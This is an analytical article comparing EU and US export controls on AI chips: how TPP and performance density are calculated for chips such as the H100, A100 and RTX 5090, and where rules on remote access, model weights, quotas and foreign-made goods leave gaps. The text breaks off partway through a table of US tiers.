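MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models perform it more than any other operation. Manufacturers count it as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula starts with a 2. In most cases, an exporter can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the rate on the data sheet by the number of bits.

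If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work with several number formats, the highest score counts. Nvidia's published rates for the H100 give these results:

- 16-bit numbers: about 990 trillion operations a second × 16 = 15,800
- 8-bit numbers: about 1,980 trillion × 8 = 15,800
- 64-bit numbers: about 67 trillion × 64 = 4,300

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than two and a half times the limit. The first two results match because the chip works twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower a chip's TPP.

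Data sheets can mislead exporters here. Nvidia's headline rates for AI work often assume "sparsity", meaning that many of a model's numbers are zero and the chip skips them, which doubles the advertised speed. The technical note counts only the "dense" rate, with nothing skipped. The outcome for the H100 is the same on either rate. But the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 on the dense rate and nearly 10,000 on the sparse one, so an exporter who used the sparse rate by mistake would have applied for a licence that the 2025 list did not require.

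The Commission's example also contains an error. According to the note, a chip can meet the threshold of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The 16-bit figure should be 375 trillion. The mistake probably comes from the US text, where the threshold is 4,800 and 300 trillion is correct. It matters for the A100, which performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, enough to meet the threshold under the example but not under the formula. The formula should prevail because it is the definition and the example only illustrates it.

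Intel's Gaudi 3 scores zero on Adjusted Peak Performance but has a TPP of roughly 26,800. However, TPP is still only a theoretical maximum for arithmetic. It does not measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange data with other chips, and both strongly affect how well the chip runs large AI models. Entry 3A501.a.16 also requires at least one "digital processing unit", so an experimental chip that does all its arithmetic with analogue circuits would fall outside it.

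### Computers that contain a listed chip

Most exporters ship servers or circuit boards, rarely bare chips. Entry 4A507 covers computers, "electronic assemblies" and components that contain at least one chip specified in 3A501.a.16, and it sets no performance limit of its own.

This makes classification much simpler than under the older computer entry, 4A003. The exporter doesn't need to work out whether the chips share memory, or whether a rack is one computer or 18. Each server in a cluster needs a licence, regardless of how it is networked to the others. A server exported without its AI chips falls outside 4A507, but the chips need a licence if they are exported separately.

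Entry 4A507 also lacks the older entry's note on computers built into other equipment. The maker of a hospital scanner containing an H100 would have to rely on a general note to Annex I, under which control depends on whether the listed components are the product's principal element and whether they could feasibly be removed or used for other purposes. A scanner worth far more than the AI server inside it would probably not be controlled under this test, though its maker would be wise to ask the national authority first.

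### The band added in 2026

The 2025 threshold left an obvious alternative for a buyer who could not get a licence. Several chips below 6,000 can do the work of one chip above it, and AI training spreads well across many chips. The 2026 list, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, therefore covers some weaker chips too. According to the National Law Review (2026), a chip falls in the new band if it meets all of these conditions:

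- its TPP is at least 1,600 but below 6,000;
- its performance density is at least 5.92;
- it is designed for data centres.

Performance density is the chip's TPP divided by its "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and many AI chips combine several in one package. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward this area. These transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, and manufacturers have used them in leading chips since the 2010s. Memory dies don't count, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding memory.

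For the A100, the calculation is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0, which only just meets the condition. If the chip's die were 18 square millimetres larger, its density would be below 5.92 and it would still need no EU licence.

Density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. With denser chips, a manufacturer can fit more computing power on each wafer, and a data centre can usually reach a given total with less space and electricity. Eight of Nvidia's small L4 cards come close to the TPP of one H100. But designers can lower a chip's density to avoid the controls by switching off parts of it, because the whole die still counts. Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 made for China, does less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic on a die of about the same size, so its density is only about 2.9.

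The third condition keeps ordinary graphics cards out of the new band. The National Law Review calls the definition of a data centre broad. It includes any facility that centrally houses, connects and operates computing and network equipment to store, process or transmit data, together with its power and cooling systems, so a university's server room probably qualifies.

It is harder to decide which chips count as designed for a data centre. Nvidia uses the same large die, AD102, in the L40S, a server card, and in the RTX 4090, a card for video games. The L40S has a TPP of almost 5,900 and a density of more than 9, so it narrowly escaped the 2025 threshold but falls within the new band. The RTX 4090 falls outside the band if officials look at the finished product. If they looked only at the die, they would struggle to say which purpose Nvidia designed it for.

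### How the US limits differ

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main limits in 3A090 in October 2023. Paragraph a covers the chips of greatest concern to BIS, and paragraph b covers a less powerful group.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Data centre condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since November 2025 | 6,000 or more | Any | None |
| EU, since November 2026 | 1,600 to below 6,000 | 5.92 or more | Designed for data centres |
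| US 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | None |
| US 3A090.a | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Designed or marketed for data centres |
| US 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Designed or marketed for data centres |
| US 3A090.b | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Designed or marketed for data centres |

The law firm Crowell & Moring described the 2025 update as a further alignment of the EU's list with US controls. For AI chips, the two matched only loosely until the 2026 update, which adopted the US density limit of 5.92 and the lower TPP limit of 1,600. The two remaining differences are that the EU uses TPP alone only from 6,000, compared with 4,800 in the United States, and that it has no counterpart to paragraph b of the US entry.

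The table below applies these limits to nine chips. The TPP figures come from the manufacturers' published peak rates without sparsity. The densities are approximate because some die sizes are third-party estimates.

| Chip | Main use | TPP | Density | EU list of 2025 | EU list of 2026 | US 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Data centres | About 26,800 | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes (a) |
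| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | About 15,800 | About 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes (a) |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Games | About 6,700 | About 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes (a) |
| AMD MI250 | Data centres | About 5,800 | About 4 | No | No | Yes (a) |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Games | About 5,300 | About 9 | No | No | Yes (a) |
| Nvidia A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | About 6.0 | No | Yes | Yes (a) |
| AMD MI210 | Data centres | About 2,900 | About 4 | No | No | Yes (b) |
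| Nvidia H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | About 2.9 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia L4 | Data centres (running models) | About 1,940 | About 6.6 | No | Yes | Yes (a) |

Until the 2026 update, neither the A100 nor the L4 needed an EU licence as a single chip. The older computer entry did not cover the usual eight-chip A100 server either, because the server's Adjusted Peak Performance is only about 47 weighted teraflops and the limit is 70. The first US rule, in 2022, was widely understood to target the A100. EU law began to cover it four years later, when many of the A100s leaving Europe are likely to be second-hand.

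AMD's MI250 falls into the largest remaining gap. It consists of two big dies and was built for scientific supercomputers as well as AI, which explains its modest density. The United States covers it because its TPP is above 4,800, but in the EU its TPP is slightly too low for the first band and its density is too low for the second. The MI210 has half the silicon and falls under the American paragraph b, which the EU has not copied. A manufacturer could use the same gap deliberately by designing a chip with a TPP of 5,900 and a total die area of more than 1,000 square millimetres, split across two dies. It would cost more to make than a denser chip, but it would need no EU licence.

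The H20 falls outside both entries, but only narrowly outside the American one. It is 32 points short of the 2,400 limit in one line of paragraph b, and its density is slightly below the 3.2 limit in the other. Nvidia evidently designed it that way. The chip is still good at running trained models, because its memory is faster than that of the original H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the speed of the chip's memory and of its links to other chips. US officials began approving sales again later that year. European authorities have no equally quick way to control a type of chip. They can notify an exporter about a suspect end-use under Article 4, or a government can change its national list.

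### Gaming cards

The RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300 and is not designed for data centres, so neither EU band covers it. Nvidia advertises its successor, the RTX 5090, at 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, assuming 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the sparsity and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of about 6,700. This puts the RTX 5090 in the upper band, which has no data centre condition, so the wording of the 2025 entry covers the card and any desktop computer that contains one. A shop in Vienna needs a licence to send such a computer to a customer in Belgrade or Istanbul.

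The member states may not have intended this. The condition in the 2026 band suggests that they wanted to spare consumer products, and few licensing offices will welcome applications for single gaming computers. But the entry has no exception for small quantities or private buyers.

The United States lists both cards because its own data centre condition applies only below a TPP of 4,800. However, it has a licence exception for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which in some cases requires the exporter to notify BIS first. Nvidia also sold a slower version of the RTX 5090 in China, advertised at 2,375 trillion operations a second. By the same arithmetic, its TPP is 4,750, just under the American limit. The EU could achieve something like the US exception with a general authorisation for consumer cards, or by extending the data centre condition to the upper band with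 a higher limit.

### Software, technology and chipmaking equipment

Other entries in Annex I cover much of what a company needs to design and make these chips. Entry 3E001 covers the technology to develop or produce them, and 4E001 covers the technology to develop, produce or use the computers that contain them. Entry 4D001 covers software specially designed to develop or produce such computers. The 2025 text is less consistent about design tools for the chips themselves. The general software entry, 3D001, lists quantum amplifiers and chipmaking equipment but not 3A501.a.16, so design software for AI chips falls under Annex I mainly if it is for the newest "gate-all-around" transistors, in entry 3D006. Entry 3E001 also exempts the design kits that chip factories give their customers unless the kits include libraries for items in 3A001, and this condition does not mention 3A501. For equipment,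 3B501 added precise lithography machines that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, tools for etching, for depositing thin layers of metal and for growing silicon crystals, and protective films for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) masks. The 2026 list added tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium, equipment to coat and develop the light-sensitive layer for EUV printing, mask inspection machines and two kinds of wafer cleaners, according to the National Law Review. It also covers masks for AI chips, which carry the circuit pattern. High-bandwidth memory, which the United States has controlled in its own paragraph of 3A090 since December 2024, does not appear in the EU's 3A501 of 2025 or in the National Law Review's account of the 2026 additions.

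### What an exporter has to do differently

Sales of AI servers within the EU still need no licence, but exporters now need an authorisation to send them anywhere outside it. The requirement also covers shipments that aren't sales. A data centre in Finland that returns a faulty H100 server to a manufacturer in Taiwan for repair is exporting a listed item. A company that does this regularly would do better with a global licence than with a separate application for each server.

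Exports to close partners are much easier because the general authorisation EU001 covers AI chips. It excludes mainly nuclear, missile and biological items, together with the most sensitive goods in Annex IV.

Resale from an EU001 country falls under that country's own law, and some of these countries are aligning their controls with the EU's. Mondaq (2026) expected a Norwegian update after the new EU list took effect. Crowell & Moring reported that Britain planned its own update for 16 December 2025, partly to match the EU's changes. If an EU001 country does not list a chip, a buyer there may be able to resell it without restriction under EU law.

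For every other destination, including South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India, the exporter needs an individual or global licence. The entries don't specify when to grant one. The EU has no common licensing policy for AI chips and no presumption for or against sales to China, so each national authority weighs the general criteria in Article 15.

Listing also brings more AI servers under the regulation's lighter rules on brokering, technical assistance and transit, which apply if the goods may be used for a purpose covered by Article 4.

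Exporters also have little time to adapt. The Brussels Times reported in September 2026 that the second update would enter into force on publication, after a two-month scrutiny period. The Official Journal published it only a day before it took effect. A dealer who had agreed in the summer to deliver A100 servers to Singapore in December then needed a licence to do so.

### The ban on sales to Russia

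For Russia, listing in Annex I leads to a ban instead of a licence requirement. The EU's main sanctions regulation against Russia, Regulation 833/2014, defines dual-use goods and technology as those in Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. It prohibits selling, supplying, transferring or exporting them to persons in Russia or for use there, with narrow exceptions. When the Commission adds an item to Annex I, the ban covers it from the same day, without a new sanctions decision. The ban therefore covered chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more from 15 November 2025, and the lower band from 20 November 2026.

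The ban is broader than the export rules in that it prohibits the sale itself. A broker in Paris could not sell servers from Taiwan to a Russian company, whatever the buyer wanted them for.

The new entries probably changed little for Russia, since the EU had already banned sales of most processors under Annex VII of the sanctions regulation. According to the National Law Review, an item deleted from Annex I may still be banned under Annex VII. Smuggling through third countries is a larger problem than open sales, and listing helps there mainly because officials now see applications for exports to those countries.

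### Two licences for one server

If a shipment from Europe also needs US permission, the exporter must obtain both licences. The German authority can still refuse a licence after the United States has approved the shipment, and holding a German licence is no defence under US law.

The two requirements overlap only in part, because they cover different destinations. Annex I applies to all exports from the EU. The American rules of October 2023 required a licence to send the chips in 3A090 to China and many countries in the Middle East, Central Asia and elsewhere. They also required one for sales to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer was. Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea were not among the listed destinations. Under those rules, an H100 server going from Rotterdam to Abu Dhabi would need both licences, while one going to a Malaysian-owned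 data centre in Johor would need only the European one. The EU entry therefore adds the most for destinations that the United States leaves open, including some from which buyers could resell chips to China.

### Guidance and licensing figures

Exporters have little official help with these questions. The Commission provides a spreadsheet that matches customs codes with control numbers, but AEB warns that it is not legally binding. It also cannot show whether a chip like the RTX 5090 is controlled, because customs codes describe the kind of product and not its speed. The exporter has to calculate the TPP and, if it falls in the lower band, find out the die size. Data sheets often omit this, so distributors will usually have to ask the manufacturer.

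There are also no figures yet on how many licences for AI chips European authorities have granted or refused. The latest data, published in June 2026 in the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), are for 2024. If the Commission keeps to the same schedule, the figures for 2025 will appear in mid-2027 and cover less than seven weeks of the first entry being in force. The lower band's first full year will be 2027, and figures for that year will be due around the middle of 2029.

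## What a list of goods does not reach

The chip entries in Annex I let a European official stop an AI server at the border, but a foreign customer can use the same server remotely while it stays in Europe. The entries also don't cover finished AI models, limit how many chips a country receives, track chips after delivery, or apply to chips that factories elsewhere make with European machines. The United States has tried rules on all of these since 2022, but it has dropped its control on model weights and its national quotas for chips, so the gap between American and European rules is narrower than it was in early 2025.

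### Renting computing power

Suppose a data centre in Finland rents a company in Shenzhen remote access to 1,000 H100s. Under the EU definition of "export", which EU Monitor reproduces, the servers would have to leave the EU, but they stay in Finland. The customer doesn't receive any technology either, because using an H100 does not teach it how to build one. On the plain wording, the operator therefore needs no EU licence, although it would need one to ship a single H100 to the same customer.

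If the customer uses the cluster to design a missile's nose cone, however, the finished file may itself be listed technology, and it leaves the EU when the customer downloads it. It is hard to say who the exporter is. DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), a draft by the European digital industry association, would assign responsibility to the party that caused the transfer. Here that is the customer in Shenzhen, whom Finnish officials cannot easily reach. The operator normally doesn't know what its customers compute.

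Official guidance has not settled any of this. Recital 11 of the regulation calls for harmonised interpretations for "transmissions to a cloud", but the European Union had in mind European firms storing their own controlled designs on foreign servers. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU asked for clearer rules in October 2021 and again in *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025). It wanted the European Commission to explain what counts as an export in the cloud, who the exporter is, and which activities fall outside the rules. According to the Commission, member states discussed intangible transfers and the definition of "exporter" in 2024, but the guidelines it lists from that year cover surveillance equipment and licensing statistics.

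The industry argues that a user who never gets access to the underlying code receives no export. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) pointed out that Britain takes a similar view of software that customers use online without downloading. Customers who rent bare computing power receive even less of the provider's software, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

Licensing authorities might be able to control rentals through the regulation's rules on technical assistance. The definition of such assistance ends with "any other technical service", including services by electronic means. An authority could argue that running a customer's programs on a listed server is a technical service related to a listed item. It could then require a licence under Article 8, once it had told the operator that the server might serve a purpose covered by Article 4. The argument is weak because the definition's examples,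 such as repair, testing and training, all concern help with an item rather than its use. No authority appears to have tried it. In its sanctions package of October 2025, the EU acted more directly and banned the sale of AI and high-performance computing services to Russian companies.

American law, like the plain wording of the EU regulation, long did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS had advised that providers of computing capacity were not subject to its rules because they sent users no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rules of October 2023, which restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, did not expressly mention rentals. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but apparently could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became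 some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a US licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that AI chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The limit can apply to one data centre or to several that share their workloads, and renting through an intermediary does not avoid it. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them to the bureau.

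The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At their full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, these chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold the United States set in 2025 for its control on model weights. They could perform a hundredth of that in about 16 days. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data. The rule therefore makes it hard for a Chinese company to train the largest models on rented American chips in one place, but not to train smaller models or run existing ones.

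The Finnish operator would need a US licence for its customer in Shenzhen, since 1,000 H100s come to almost 16 million TPP. If it was already serving that customer before the rule appeared, it would have 90 days from the effective date to get the licence. BIS applies a law about goods to this case by treating a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, even if nobody moves them. The EU regulation has no similar concept.

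The American rule might not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS also argues that its existing rules already required a licence where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, which many operators in South-East Asia will dispute.

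### Model weights

A developer can send a finished AI model abroad as a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Neither the Wassenaar list nor Annex I has an entry for such files, so weights need a licence only if they count as software or technology under another entry.

Model weights fit the definition of software badly. In both the Wassenaar and EU lists, software means programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. The definition of technology suits them better. It covers the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and its examples of technical data include models, formulae and tables.

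The General Technology Note limits the controls to technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. A chatbot's weights do not meet that definition, since they are not needed to make an H100. A model trained specifically to design listed AI chips or missile guidance systems is a harder case. Its weights could fall under the entry covering the technology for those items, so an exporter would be wise to ask before sending them.

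Even if officials treated weights as software, the General Software Note would not bring them under control, because it only grants exemptions, including one for software in the public domain. Both lists define "in the public domain" as available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Weights that anyone may download and pass on would qualify, but those published under licences that limit who may use or redistribute them may not qualify. The exemption does not cover the secret weights of closed models, but their owners do not need it while no entry on either list covers the weights.

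In January 2025, BIS created an entry for model weights, 4E091, as part of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless those weights were published. The United States also claimed control over some weights that foreign companies produced abroad with advanced chips. A threshold based on training computation has two weaknesses: an official cannot tell from the file how much computation went into it, and developers learn to reach the same ability with less.

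BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule removed entry 4E091, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also removed the part that covered foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Neither the United States nor the EU now has a list entry for model weights. The new American rule still affects some models indirectly. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies if a customer from elsewhere rents the chips to train a model for a company in an embargoed country.

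Online access to a closed model raises the same issue as renting chips. The user sends questions and receives answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The industry reads the EU regulation as not treating this as an export.

### Quantity

The number of AI chips a buyer holds matters at least as much as their type. A university with eight H100s can run useful models, but a company with 100,000 can train a leading one. The Wassenaar states founded the Arrangement partly to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, yet neither the Arrangement nor the EU regulation limits how many listed items a country may receive.

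An EU licensing officer can consider quantity in a single application, for example by asking why a small firm wants 5,000 chips, but nobody has to track the total across applications. Under the regulation, authorities consult one another mainly about refusals. If ten member states each approved 2,000 H100s for different buyers in Malaysia, none would have to tell the others before deciding, and the Commission's annual statistics come out too late to warn them. Exporters can ship any number of chips to the friendly countries covered by general authorisation EU001 without applying for individual licences.

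The United States tried national quotas in the Diffusion Rule. Each country in a large middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the quota. An exporter could send a recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit on remote access. The rule of November 2026 removed both the quotas and the exception for small orders.

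Neither the US nor the EU therefore has a national quota in force. The limit of 12 million TPP restricts what each data centre can provide to companies from embargoed countries, but a country can have any number of data centres. US officials can still count chips better than European officials because one agency handles all the licences. Exporters who use the exemption for American-owned recipients in Malaysia and four other countries must also report the recipient, quantity and TPP of each delivery every month. The EU could copy this reporting without setting a quota.

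### Conditions after delivery

A European authority has most of its influence before the goods leave the EU. It can demand an end-use statement and ask the buyer to promise not to resell. If a data centre in Johor breaks that promise, the authority can refuse the next application to supply it, but the EU regulation does not bind a Malaysian company that sells servers inside Malaysia. In 2024, member states discussed the re-export of EU goods from other countries, but the Commission's report records no outcome. Wassenaar offers only voluntary guidance on re-exports.

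American law stays with the product. A Malaysian company that sends an H100 on to another country can need a US licence, and it can break US law without ever having dealt with an American. BIS has tried to add three further kinds of condition for AI chips:

- **Approved data centres.** In 2024, BIS opened its Validated End User programme to data centres. An operator that passed a review of its security and its customers could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule of November 2026 abolished the data centre version, and the general programme remains.
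- **Control of later use.** This has been in force since 19 November 2026. If an operator starts to serve a restricted customer above the limit, it must get a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Suppliers must warn recipients of this, and BIS expects them to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships.
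- **Location checks.** Members of Congress proposed in 2025, in the Chip Security Act, that exported AI chips should be able to confirm where they are. The law firms' accounts of the November 2026 rule mention no such requirement.

A location check could measure how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a server in Singapore. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The method cannot pinpoint a building, and a slow reply may only mean a poor connection. It also does not show who is using the chip, so a company in Shenzhen that rents time on a server in Johor would pass the check.

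European authorities could set some conditions without new legislation. For example, an authority could license chip exports to an operator in Johor on condition that it reports who its customers are once a year, and refuse a licence for the next batch if it does not. This would work with regular buyers, but hardly at all with a trading company that orders once and disappears.

### Goods made abroad

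Under both instruments, a state mainly controls what leaves its own territory. TSMC makes H100s in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. When a Taiwanese firm ships those chips to the Middle East, it needs no licence from the Netherlands or any other EU state.

The United States controls such shipments through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. BIS first checks whether an AI chip meets the thresholds in its own control list, and then whether the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or was made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced chip factory uses US equipment, so nearly all leading chips qualify wherever they are made.

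This is the part of the American system that has lasted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added further rules of this kind in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). When BIS abolished the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the rule for AI chips and its worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A foreign-made chip under the rule stays subject to US law after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

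ASML's machines would give the EU the industrial basis for a similar rule, but the EU has never claimed that power. It has objected for decades when Washington applies American law to European companies, and a 1996 regulation forbids EU firms to comply with certain US sanctions, originally those on Cuba, Libya and Iran. An EU rule on chips made with ASML machines would be hard to reconcile with that position. It would also invite a dispute with Taiwan and the United States over chips that American officials already control.

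### A missile institute looking for chips

To see how far the catch-all control in Article 4 can fill these gaps, suppose that an institute in Xi'an designs missiles for the Chinese army and obtains computing power through a trading company in Kuala Lumpur. The AMD MI210, a data centre chip, meets the American limits but not the European ones.

| What the institute does through the trading company | EU regulation | US rules since 19 November 2026 |
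|---|---|---|
| Buys H100 servers from a Dutch dealer | Licence under Annex I | Licence |
| Buys MI210 servers from a Dutch dealer | Licence only if the dealer knows the purpose or the authority steps in | Licence |
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Finland | No export, so no licence | Licence |
| Rents 500 H100s in Finland | No export, so no licence | Probably none, unless the institute takes more than half of the data centre's computing power |
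| Rents 1,000 H100s in Johor that a Dutch dealer delivered last year | No control after delivery | Licence for the operator |
| Obtains a closed model's weights from a European developer | Licence only if the developer knows the purpose or the authority steps in | No entry for weights |

Article 4 can help with the MI210 servers and the weights, because both involve a dual-use item leaving the EU. But it applies only if someone knows about the missiles, and the trading company is unlikely to mention them. Suspicion alone would oblige a dealer in Antwerp to apply for a licence, but not one in Rotterdam. The Flemish decree that sets this rule dates from December 2025, a month after the first AI chip entry took effect. Its clause, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), still covers only the export of "non-listed dual-use items".

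Which clause applies also depends on what the institute makes. If its missiles can carry nuclear warheads, the clause on weapons of mass destruction applies. For ordinary anti-ship missiles, the authority would have to rely on the narrower military clause, and it is doubtful whether that clause covers China or servers.

Many buyers who worry Washington don't make weapons. iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company on the US Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Article 4 would not have stopped the rentals, because nothing was exported. It would probably not have stopped a sale either, since speech recognition fits neither clause unless someone can link it to a weapons project.

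The catch-all in Article 4 applies only to exports, so it does not cover the rentals in Finland. Even if Finnish intelligence learned exactly who was using the 1,000 H100s and why, the licensing office could not use it. The office could try the untested argument about technical assistance, or the government could use whatever powers it has under sanctions or national security law.

### Whether the EU should fill the gaps

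The argument that these gaps are defects starts from the purpose of the chip entries. All 27 governments agreed that the most powerful AI chips should not go to dangerous users, and a user who rents a chip gets nearly everything that a buyer gets. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. The growth of chip imports in South-East Asia fits that description. The EU's legislators also expected to have to respond to new risks. In recital 10 of the regulation, they wanted member states to coordinate their responses to emerging technologies and then seek equivalent international controls.

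The opposing case is that these instruments exist to keep weapons and the goods used to make them out of the wrong hands, and that computing power is too general for them. The Wassenaar Arrangement singles out no country, so it could hardly adopt the American limit on remote access, which applies to companies based on where they are headquartered. Its founders also declared in 1996 that it would not impede genuine civil trade. SIPRI (2021) noted that dual-use controls already catch many harmless transfers, such as software for self-driving cars. Almost all cloud customers are harmless too. An EU rule on rentals would require every provider to investigate who owns its customers, and the EU's small licensing offices would have to judge the results. Customers who disliked the questions could move to providers elsewhere, including Chinese ones.

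These objections are stronger for some gaps than for others. They are strong against quotas, which ration a product among countries whether or not any buyer is dangerous. They are also fairly strong against a general control on weights, which even the United States never enforced. To adopt a foreign direct product rule, the EU would have to reverse its position on American law, and Washington already covers most of the chips the rule would reach.

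These objections are much weaker against a narrow rule on rentals. As the law stands, Finland can refuse a licence to export 1,000 H100s to the missile institute, but the institute needs no licence to rent the same chips the next day. Legislators could close that gap by adding the supply of large amounts of computing power to the definition of technical assistance, with a limit like the American one. Providers would then need a licence only if the authorities had warned them of an Article 4 purpose, and those who knew of one would have to report it. Ordinary customers would notice no change, and the rule would not have to name any country. It would not cover iFlytek or most of the other companies the United States wants to slow down, because they are not weapons programmes.

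## How the United States sorts friendly states

American officials have to decide how many AI chips to let into friendly countries whose own rules have these gaps. A "partial ally" is a friendly state that applies general dual-use controls but is not given full access to AI chips or fully trusted with them. No government appears to use the phrase as a legal category, and US regulations instead sort "destinations" into groups. The nearest official wording dates from May 2025, when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last week of the Biden administration. The bureau said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

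A formal alliance doesn't guarantee access to AI chips. US law gives "major non-NATO allies" privileges in arms sales and defence research. Brazil and Thailand both have that status, but exporters have needed a US licence to send them AI chips since 19 November 2026.

### Country groups

BIS keeps a table of country groups in its regulations. A country can belong to several groups, and each licensing rule refers to the groups it needs. These matter most for AI chips:

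- **A:1** contains most Wassenaar participants, but not Russia or Ukraine.
- **A:5** contains nearly 40 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta.
- **A:6** is a smaller group of partners with fewer privileges, including Cyprus, Malta, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan.
- **D:1 and D:4** contain countries that worry Washington over national security and missile technology respectively.
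- **D:5** contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

Under the chip rules of October 2023, an exporter needed a licence for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in D:4 because of its missiles, but it was exempt because it is also in A:6. The requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Germany and Poland were in A:5, so neither was affected.

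A country can change groups for reasons unrelated to its export controls. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) listed Cambodia among the embargoed countries in January 2025. The White House announced in October 2025 that it had lifted the embargo, and BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 the following February. The removal freed Cambodian companies from the restrictions that apply to firms from embargoed countries wherever they operate.

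### Exceptions for states with matching controls

In September 2024 BIS began to reward governments for the controls they had adopted. It added quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, 3D metal printers and technology for the newest transistors to the US control list, and required a licence to export them to almost every destination. It then created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, for countries with equivalent controls. A table on the BIS website shows which countries qualify for each item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for etching tools. Japan and the United Kingdom were among the first to qualify.

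This exception favoured governments that had enacted the common text on quantum computers and chipmaking after the proposals stalled in Vienna, whether or not they belonged to Wassenaar. It did not cover AI chips, so a state gained nothing under it by adding them to its control list.

Three months later the bureau used a cruder method. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US license requirements to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China, but exempted shipments from more than 30 countries. The Netherlands and Japan, the two most important suppliers outside the United States, were exempt because they already required export licenses for such equipment. The list also included Poland and Portugal, which make so little of it that Washington gave up almost no control by exempting them. South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia were not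 exempt.

### The three tiers of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule appeared six weeks after the December exemptions and sorted the same states differently. It required a US licence to send powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement for some destinations. Lawyers and journalists called the resulting groups tiers.

| Tier | Destinations | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
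| Top | 18 states and territories | No licence for buyers based and headquartered there |
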